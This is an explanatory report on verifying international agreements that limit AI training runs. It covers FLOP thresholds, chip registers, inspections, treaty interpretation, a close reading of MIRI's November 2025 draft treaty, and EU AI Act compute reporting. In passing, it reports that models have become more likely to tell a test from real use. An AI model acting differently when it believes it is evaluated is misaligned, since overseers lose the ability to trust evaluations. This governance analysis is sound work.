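# Verification and inspection duties in international agreements on AI training runs

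## What an agreement on training runs would have to check

An international agreement on AI training runs would limit or track the very large computations that produce frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which write, program and solve scientific problems at the limit of current technology. A government that signs such an agreement gives up something it may value highly, and it will want evidence that the other parties have done the same. The agreement therefore needs rules on what each party discloses about its chips and computing, what instruments may record, and which buildings foreign inspectors may enter. Those rules are hard to write, partly because the technology is hard to observe and partly because even an ordinary phrase like "training run" can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

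As of December 2026, no international agreement limiting training runs appears to be in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU ratified in May, has no provision for monitoring AI research and development, according to OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*. The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They have also agreed to keep humans in military decisions, but this agreement does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

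### How developers train a model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm compares its output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model.

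The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. Pre-training is the first and largest, taking weeks or months and using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training covers all later training of the same model, such as fine-tuning on selected data, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. It has traditionally needed less computing and much more human labour than pre-training. The stages overlap, and developers often continue fine-tuning a model after its release, so training has no natural end point. Using the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Most chips that do inference can also train models, so an operator's assurance that a building is used only for inference needs checking.

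### Measuring a run in FLOP

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. An outsider who cannot see the count itself can estimate it:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Assume, for round numbers, a peak of 10^15 operations per second for each chip and a utilisation of 40 percent. Then:

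50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

All of these inputs are illustrative, and they differ in how easily a foreign government could learn them. Inspectors can count chips. The manufacturer publishes the peak rate, though it varies with the numerical precision the developer chooses. Utilisation is mostly known only to the operator. The same run comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation and about 1.9 × 10^26 at 50 percent, so utilisation could determine whether the run exceeds a legal limit of 1.5 × 10^26. If a party owns several types of chip, an agreement can convert them all into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100.

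Drafters accept this imprecision because the alternatives, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide, whereas computing on this scale needs chips, buildings and electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the views of independent scientists and does not speak for the UN, adds that the chip supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The computing used in frontier training had also doubled about every six months for a decade, so a developer could hardly stay at the frontier without it. Drafters therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which a duty or a ban applies. The EU's AI Act has one, with its own rules on what to count, and so does the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November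 2025.

Governments care about capability, though, and FLOP tracks it loosely. For years better models came mainly from larger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. A threshold for pre-training misses both. It also misses distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it spreads capability more than it advances the frontier, but a treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities out of many hands would still have to cover it. Algorithms also improve, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a better model each year.

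Even MIRI, which supports thresholds, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy in the *Summary* of its research on verification. The full research, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), uses a pre-training threshold as a stand-in for international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a given development is safe. Scher and Thiergart would prefer safety cases, but judged the science of AI safety too immature to say what one should contain. That seems a fair reason to start with FLOP, but it doesn't justify fixing the number permanently. A treaty that lets parties revise the threshold has to say who decides and how.

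### Four claims, and the duties that go with them

A party to an agreement may have to back up its claims about how many chips exist, where they are, what they are computing, and what the resulting model can do. Scher and Thiergart treat counting chips as part of locating them, but the two are worth separating because a government could give the correct address of every chip it has declared and still own others.

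Declaration, monitoring, inspection and verification also need to be distinguished. A declaration is a party's required statement about its chips, sites or training runs. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information, by people or by instruments such as cameras and power meters. A state can also use its own satellites and sensors, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. An inspection is a visit, either a routine one to a declared site or a short-notice challenge inspection of a site that another party suspects. Verification is a government's judgement, based on all of this, about whether its partner complies. If an operator declares 50,000 chips, a camera records the loading dock and inspectors count the racks, another government must still weigh that evidence and decide whether to believe it before verification is complete.

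| Claim | Declaration | Monitoring | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Production, imports and stocks | Output of chip factories, shipments | Counts at factories and data centres |
| Where they are | Sites, with the chips at each | Cameras, remote location checks | Visits to confirm counts and look for tampering |
| What they are computing | Logs of work, notice of large runs | Power use, network traffic | Examination of equipment and records, re-running of selected work |
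| What the model can do | Test results, identity of the model tested | Checks that the model in use is the one tested | Evaluation by outsiders on secure hardware |

The narrow supply chain makes chips easier to count. Governments can establish a starting inventory from declarations and visits, then track new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and matter less when training can be distributed across many sites. Using the figures above, ten linked sites of 5,000 chips each would match the 50,000-chip cluster, minus any loss from slower connections. The method is weakest for chips that left the factory before anyone kept a register, because counting the chips at a known site doesn't reveal whether there are more elsewhere.

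Location is easier to check for chips that inspectors already know about. If the host lets them in, inspectors can visit, count the chips and install cameras with today's technology. Chips could also be located remotely by having each one answer signals from servers in several known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and an attacker who extracts the key can answer for it from somewhere else. A chip's location also does not establish whose work it is doing, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

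Establishing what chips compute is harder. One approach is compute accounting: the operator logs its work, outsiders confirm enough of the log, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The share it must account for depends on the period covered, so a treaty would need to state that period to define the duty. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the operator must account for roughly 39 million of them, or 36 percent, to exclude such a run. Over a full year the site has 438 million, and the operator must account for 84 percent, because it could have spread the run across all twelve months.

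Confirming the log is difficult because it involves code, data and weights, which companies and governments most want to protect. Outsiders could re-run a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. They can try to tell training from inference by power use, though a well-funded state could disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but have a low-bandwidth link to the outside, which can carry text to users but not the constant traffic of a large training run.

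The claim about what a model can do matters most to the parties and is the hardest for them to check. Inspectors would need to know that they had the right model, that neither side was stealing secrets during the test, and that the test measured what it was supposed to. Sealed areas of a chip, which run only code approved by both parties, may help with identity and secrecy, but they don't improve the test itself. MIRI wrote in 2026 that capabilities were outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

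Experts disagree about how soon verification could work. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the technical methods need years of development but that physical access can often substitute for them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. For mechanisms built into chips, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. These opinions are not independent, because Scher also co-wrote the study by Harack and colleagues, and he and Trager both took part in the roundtable behind the board's brief. No one has tried a full scheme under a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes layers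 that rely on personnel as well as technical layers on and off the chip. If the hardware is late, an early agreement will depend on people, visits and records, and therefore on clauses about who may see what.

### Why states read the same clause differently

No drafter can remove all doubt from such clauses. The legal commentary *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* treats this as true of every legal text, national or international. It covers Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main rule states use to settle what a treaty means. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. This matters less because lawyers generally regard Articles 31 to 33 as customary international law, as Aceris Law notes, and custom also binds states outside the convention.

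Under Article 31, a reader interprets a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The reader must also take into account later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

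A treaty might ban any "training run" above 10^26 FLOP without defining the phrase. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, stops, and post-trains it three months later with another 4 × 10^25, governments could disagree in good faith about whether it broke the ban. The developer's government could argue that a run, in the ordinary sense, is something that starts and stops, so there were two runs, both under the limit. A rival government could point to a preamble about limiting dangerous models and argue that the ban would fail its purpose if developers could split up training, so there was one illegal run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

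Later conduct might settle the matter. If both governments had declared post-training separately for years and treated the totals as separate, that practice would favour the developer's side, although the rival's silence might show only that it had not noticed. It would be safer for the parties to record their shared reading in an agreed statement, perhaps after talks in a consultative commission, a standing body for such disputes. Without such a statement, Article 32 lets a reader consult the negotiating record where the meaning remains ambiguous. Article 33 makes each official language version equally authoritative unless the parties provide otherwise, so a difference between the English and Chinese texts could supply another argument.

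Article 31 does not rank these considerations in a way that would force one answer. According to a United Nations record, Nolte, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, told the commission that Articles 31 and 32 set no hard and fast rules and require the interpreter to consider different means of interpretation. The result matters because, under Article 60 of the same convention, violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose is a material breach. In a two-party treaty, such a breach entitles the other side to suspend or end the whole agreement. A ban on runs above a threshold would almost certainly be an essential provision. The rival government could then claim a right to suspend or end the agreement over a model that the developer's government sincerely believed was legal.

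## A full draft agreement: the MIRI text of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty on training runs from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It has fifteen articles, which go into details such as voting rules and the number of inspections a year, and notes explaining the drafting choices. MIRI presents it as an example of such an agreement. The drafters warn that the numbers are guesses, and much of the detail would go into annexes that haven't been written yet. But the text is specific enough that a reader can follow one training run through the articles and find where two governments would disagree.

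Article I, the core commitment, forbids each party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Parties must also prevent activities that "materially advance" toward it. Scher and colleagues added this second duty because nobody knows how much further progress would be too much. Inspectors would struggle to apply this phrase on its own, since nearly all research on general-purpose AI arguably leads toward more capable systems. The later articles therefore translate it into measurable quantities and lists that a technical body can update.

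Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and those limits must be reported and approved in advance, and smaller runs need neither step. The limits are low compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the illustrative run on 50,000 chips in the previous section would use 160 times the limit. The drafters wanted a margin in case better algorithms make small runs dangerous. They counted between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP and would let people keep using them, partly because the weights of many are already public. The lower limit on post-training is meant to stop developers from substantially modifying those older models.

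The first possible dispute is over whether the post-training limit applies to new models. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and post-trains it with another 2 × 10^23. The total is half the main limit, but Article II defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, so the second step is twice the post-training limit. The developer's government could cite the notes, according to which this limit is meant for models older than the agreement, while a rival government could cite the definition, which has no such restriction. Article II also doesn't establish when one "computational process" ends and another begins, which leaves open whether a developer must add successive runs together, a question the EU has answered in its own way.

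An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) run the system. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. The CTB employs the technical staff, receives the declarations and coordinates inspections under a Director-General whom the Council appoints.

### One run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP

Suppose a French company plans a training run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and France has joined the agreement but has no seat on the Council. The run is five times the reporting threshold and a twentieth of the threshold for the ban. It would take about 42 minutes on the 50,000-chip cluster from the previous section, so the procedure will last far longer than the run.

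Before the run starts, France must give the CTB all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. CTB staff may read the material at the training site or through a secure channel, under supervision, with a log of who opened what. If they can't see enough of the data, the CTB may refuse the run for that reason alone. The CTB also approves in advance a set of small changes that the company may make during the run, and the company's government must report each one when it happens.

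Then two groups of inspectors, one representing the United States and the other China, come to the site. Both must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on a list of permitted ones, which the CTB maintains. They may not remove data or storage devices. Either group may refuse or demand changes. Article IV doesn't require it to give reasons or to answer by a certain date, so a government could slow down a foreign competitor by delaying its answer.

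Once the run begins, the CTB can monitor it and ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), including the final one. If monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, the CTB can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs, so a result at the French company could stop similar work in Japan or Brazil. After training, the CTB can test the model under Article XIII and use the results to judge whether the thresholds are still right.

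"Worrisome" is the vaguest important term in the draft. If the half-trained model turns out to be good at finding flaws in software, one government might see a useful product for security companies and another a weapon. The article sets no test, score or list of abilities to settle the disagreement. An annex could supply one, though a fixed list would miss abilities that nobody had thought to test for. Scher (2025) acknowledged in a talk given before the draft appeared, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, how hard it is to tell benign AI from dangerous AI when checking compliance.

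The draft also leaves unclear who could cancel a pause. One paragraph of Article III gives the Council a veto over the CTB's "recommendations", and another gives each Council member a veto over its "decisions". A pause order is a decision rather than a recommendation. If the second wording governs, the United States could override an order to pause an American run. China could have prevented that run by refusing to sign at the start, but couldn't stop it once it was under way without American consent. France would have no veto under either reading.

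The checkpoints raise a further problem because two conflicting rules could apply to them. Article X obliges the CTB to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Article XIII gives parties access to models they did not train only if the owner agrees. A checkpoint is both information the CTB has received and the model itself. The French company would argue that the specific rule on models overrides the general rule on information. The United States or China could answer that Article XIII covers tests after training, not monitoring during it. Negotiators should settle this in the text, because otherwise a company that complies could lose its most valuable asset.

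The CTB may also create exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. Some exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under CTB oversight, and smaller ones could receive a presumption of approval. But a medical model may be a general one, since a system that reads scans, summarises research and discusses treatment with a doctor needs many of the same capabilities as a general assistant. Article VIII helps a little by permitting research on specific applications if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities, but somebody still has to decide when a medical model has become too general. Either Council member can veto an exemption, so a disagreement between them would normally leave the ban in place.

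### Taking intent out of the argument

A developer accused of violating a ban on trying to build superintelligence could say it was trying to build something else. A government caught running 2 × 10^24 FLOP might claim that it wanted a better weather model, and inspectors would have trouble proving what its engineers intended.

Article II avoids that argument with a presumption. If AI development lacks the CTB's explicit authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV, everyone must assume that its aim was superintelligence. The other parties then need to establish only the size of the run and the absence of permission. The definition of FLOP makes the size harder to understate. Developers often compute with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones to save time, and could claim that two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation. The draft therefore counts either the total operations or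 their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

This is probably the best piece of drafting in the text, but it makes every remaining doubt about scope more serious. Suppose the French company carries out its run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. It is unclear whether the company has violated "the limits described in Article IV". If the limits are only the two bans, it has merely failed to file a report. If the reporting threshold is also a limit, the company is presumed to have been trying to build something that could destroy humanity, even though its model is fairly small. The wording of the presumption also includes no provision for rebutting it with evidence.

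The difference could lead to violence. Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against activities aimed at superintelligence, if it has credible evidence of a violation and the action is necessary and proportionate. These actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes. Parties should use them only as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, and must state publicly what would end them. Still, presuming that an activity is aimed at superintelligence makes force easier to justify. The parties would give up little by agreeing that a missed report alone doesn't trigger the presumption.

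### Chips, sites and the limit of sixteen

Article V requires governments to bring most AI chips into places that inspectors can visit, because inspectors can only examine runs they know about. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are in machines connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. A developer can't avoid the rule by putting 160 chips in ten garages and connecting them over the internet.

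Each party has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to gather its clusters at declared sites and give the CTB a register of them. The register lists the chips' location, type, number, connections and any serial numbers. Parties must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the CTB has arranged certification of its destruction. Large data centres can usually stay where they are. Owners of small clusters keep their property too, but may have to send it to a bigger site and use it remotely.

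Under Article VI, monitors track new chips from the factory until they are installed at a declared site, and a factory where this is impossible must stop making them. Much of this monitoring would take place in Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates its membership in the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one Taiwan has for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan has not joined the nuclear treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors.

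Why 16 chips? The drafters wanted a number small enough that nobody could secretly complete a banned run below it, and large enough to leave hobbyists alone. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and roughly twice as many in 8-bit. Half of twice the peak is the peak again, so 16 chips sustain:

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

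The reporting threshold and the ban then take:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

With 16-bit arithmetic and the 40 percent utilisation of the previous section, the same chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so the drafters' assumptions are more cautious. They accept that someone could reach the lower threshold on undeclared hardware, but think two years is long enough to make reaching the upper one impractical.

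Scher and colleagues don't give the corresponding time for the post-training limit, which is designed for models that are already released and is a tenth of the main limit. Anyone with a publicly available model and 16 undeclared H100s could exceed it in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues mention that the cluster size might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double the time to 146 days, still much less than the two years for the main limit.

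The table extends the calculation to larger clusters. The last column lists the deadlines for governments to register clusters of each size under the drafters' plan for locating chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registration under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
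| 100 | 28 hours | 11.7 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with Article V, which gives parties 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. The plan allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, so a country that followed it exactly could be in breach on day 121. Negotiators could easily fix this, but if they missed it, most parties would begin the agreement in violation and could accuse each other of breaching it.

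Smaller sets of chips may stay outside declared sites, but parties must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone assembles a new cluster. One country might record every sale of a high-end chip, while another might only ask shops to report suspiciously large orders. Scher and colleagues considered requiring formal registration of all such chips and decided against it, but their notes don't describe a minimum. The lack of a minimum matters more because the starting inventory would probably be incomplete, since the drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

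### Proving that chips are doing nothing forbidden

Under Article VII, parties accept continuous on-site verification of how they use the chips in declared clusters. The CTB chooses the methods, which may include inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, devices on the chips, and re-running declared work. If the CTB concludes that the available methods don't provide "sufficient assurance", the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

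The power-off rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because inspectors need only show that they can't rule out a violation. The 50,000-chip site in the previous section had to account for 36 percent of its chip-hours over 90 days to exclude a run of 10^26 FLOP. To exclude a run of 10^24, which needs a hundredth of the computing, it would have to account for more than 99 percent. Very few logs are that complete, and a few failed jobs could use up the share allowed to go unexplained. If the parties relied on accounting alone, the low threshold would force many data centres to shut down.

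The draft also lets the CTB limit the connections between chips, a method that Scher and Thiergart had found more promising. Inspectors could then tolerate a less complete log, but the draft would still need a number or a procedure to define "sufficient". Without one, China could demand that an American site shut down over a 1 percent gap in its log, and the United States could reply that no operator does better.

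Article VII allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sites sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues included this to make the agreement acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, some of which have clusters that do no AI work. They concede that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if parties consider it unfair. The article asks the CTB to weigh a site's sensitivity against its likelihood of being used for AI. Both are high for a military AI laboratory, so one government would conclude that it needs the lightest inspection and the other that it needs the heaviest.

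All of this concerns training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially just by running. If models were that capable, inspectors would have to examine what people ask them to do, which the drafters expect to be much harder and perhaps impossible. The judgment is more than a year old, and any government considering the text would have to reassess it for current models.

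### When one party suspects another

If Chinese satellites detect a building in Nevada that uses far more electricity than its owner's business should need, China may notify the United States of its concern under Article XI, with copies to the Director-General and the Council. The United States must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 10 days for a similar reply, but the draft sets a shorter limit because computing moves quickly.

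Even so, 10,000 H100s could finish a banned run in 28 hours, before the acknowledgement was due. A cluster of 1,000 would need 11.7 days, so the clarification would arrive about a week before the run ended. Article XI sets no deadline for what the Council does next. The short deadlines are useful against a slow violation or a misunderstanding, but with a large hidden cluster they mainly affect how soon the other side learns that the run has finished.

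If the American answer is unconvincing, China may request a challenge inspection, a procedure modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The request requires credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the Council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. Both the requesting country and the host must approve the inspectors.

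The Council must approve inspections by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either can block an inspection of its own facilities or an ally's. France, which has no seat, could not block an inspection itself and would have to admit inspectors on a day's notice. The two countries whose behaviour matters most can therefore exempt themselves from the most intrusive duty in the draft. Adding members to the Council wouldn't solve this, because each new member would also have a veto. The host country's right to approve inspectors gives it a second, less obvious veto.

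The same voting rule applies when the Council decides whether a party has broken the agreement. The Council can require more monitoring, demand that a party give up hardware, or call for sanctions, but presumably it can't take these steps against the United States or China without that country's consent.

Because the United States and China lack trust in each other, Scher and colleagues have each country verify compliance independently, relying on its own intelligence services (Article X). The CTB must give both countries all its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, unfiltered. Parties also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means, or hide activities from them. The agreement protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them asylum.

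This is a strong answer for declared sites. If the United States rejected an inspection of a declared data centre in Virginia, China would still have the register, the camera footage, the power measurements and reports from on-site inspectors. An American vote could not stop Chinese analysts from reading them and drawing their own conclusions.

It is much weaker for the building in Nevada, because the CTB has no data to share about an undeclared site. China would have to rely on satellites, informants and purchasing records. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The middle of that range is the main danger, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips might escape satellites and could still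 exceed 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks. An inspection is the obvious way to settle doubts about such a site, but the suspected party can refuse it.

China could still take Protective Actions alone, because they don't need the Council's prior approval. The Council reviews them only afterwards, again by consensus. The draft therefore gives neither of the two main rivals an inspection it can insist on between reading satellite images and resorting to sanctions, sabotage or worse. A rule that treated a blocked inspection as evidence against the country that blocked it would partly fill this gap. Article II already has a similar rule for intent, but it covers only unauthorised development above the limits.

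### Changing the rules and leaving

The thresholds can't stay fixed because the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate the drafters cite. After four years at that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves now, and it would barely reach the reporting threshold. Articles VIII and IX therefore also restrict research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Verifying these restrictions depends on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside certain organisations. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and the drafters say they are not enthusiastic about it.

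If progress continues anyway, the CTB can propose lower thresholds. The Director-General may impose urgent changes immediately, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, so a single Council member could restore the old limit by withholding approval. Amendments to the main text take effect when the Council reaches consensus, and other parties may only recommend them. All parties are invited to a review conference every three years, but the draft doesn't give the conference power to change anything. The arrangement is fast and hard to weaken, but it relies on about 190 countries accepting whatever the United States and China agree between themselves.

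The agreement has no end date. Under Article XV, a party may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition also found in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must either surrender its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves or make them permanently inoperable. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

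This might work for a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China announcing that its supreme interests require it to leave and then destroying its own data centres under the other's supervision. Scher and colleagues recognise the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to keep building weapons. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. They left these out of the draft, although switches that both sides had installed in advance seem more credible than a promise to disarm when leaving.

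### What the drafters say it would cost

Scher and colleagues write that the agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaks of sensitive information through verification. They accept that a government could use centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers to control its citizens. But they argue that continuing the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, since whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain power that nobody could challenge.

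That reply, like the case for the whole agreement, depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive. The drafters believe that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement's burdens. A government that accepts this estimate may find the inspections tolerable, even with American and Chinese officials in its data centres. Better verification clauses won't persuade a government that considers the danger remote, because it would still see a large economic sacrifice and a foreign veto over its research.

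The drafters think the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will doesn't exist. The conference version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published under the same title in July repeats those judgments. Abecassis has compared the agreement to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Rivals might cooperate on that basis, but only after both have recognised the threat, and Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025.

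The MIRI text sketches a path in six stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and limited declarations about chips. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the bans and test ways to verify chip use. The full agreement would come only in the fourth stage. In the last two stages, the safety problems would be solved and then, if that succeeds, superintelligence would be built.

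The early stages could expose bad wording before much depends on it. If the two governments had to notify each other of runs above an agreed size, they would soon find out whether they counted post-training in the same way, and a mistake would cause little more than diplomatic embarrassment. Under the full text, the same mistake could lead to one of them being legally presumed to be building an AI that could destroy humanity.

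## Counting training compute under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to add up the compute used to train their AI models and to report it if the total exceeds a threshold. The Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the threshold is binding in all 27 member states. Companies whose models exceed it must make disclosures and do safety work, but the Act does not ban the models. To apply the threshold, the EU has had to answer questions that the MIRI draft leaves open, such as whether later rounds of training count as part of the earlier run.

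### What a company must report

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to test, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still lists this figure, which is ten times the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

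According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is under the threshold, they must keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists, because later training could push it over. In the notice, the company gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it reached that figure.

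The company may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its size. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't cite its safety measures as evidence, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The MIRI draft has no such procedure for rebutting its presumption about superintelligence.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on training and testing, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model has systemic risk. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

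A lower threshold helps identify which models are general-purpose. The Commission's working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the working paper with the final version. The final figure is 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it didn't mean to regulate. The threshold is only indicative, so a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall outside the rules if it could only play chess.

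A voluntary Code of Practice sets out specific measures for meeting these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, among others, have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information and access.

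The code also needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, covers only one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the commitment by looking at the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose, much as a lawyer would read a treaty under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention.

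### The first requests for information

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. In May 2026 it still depended on companies to give it access voluntarily. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

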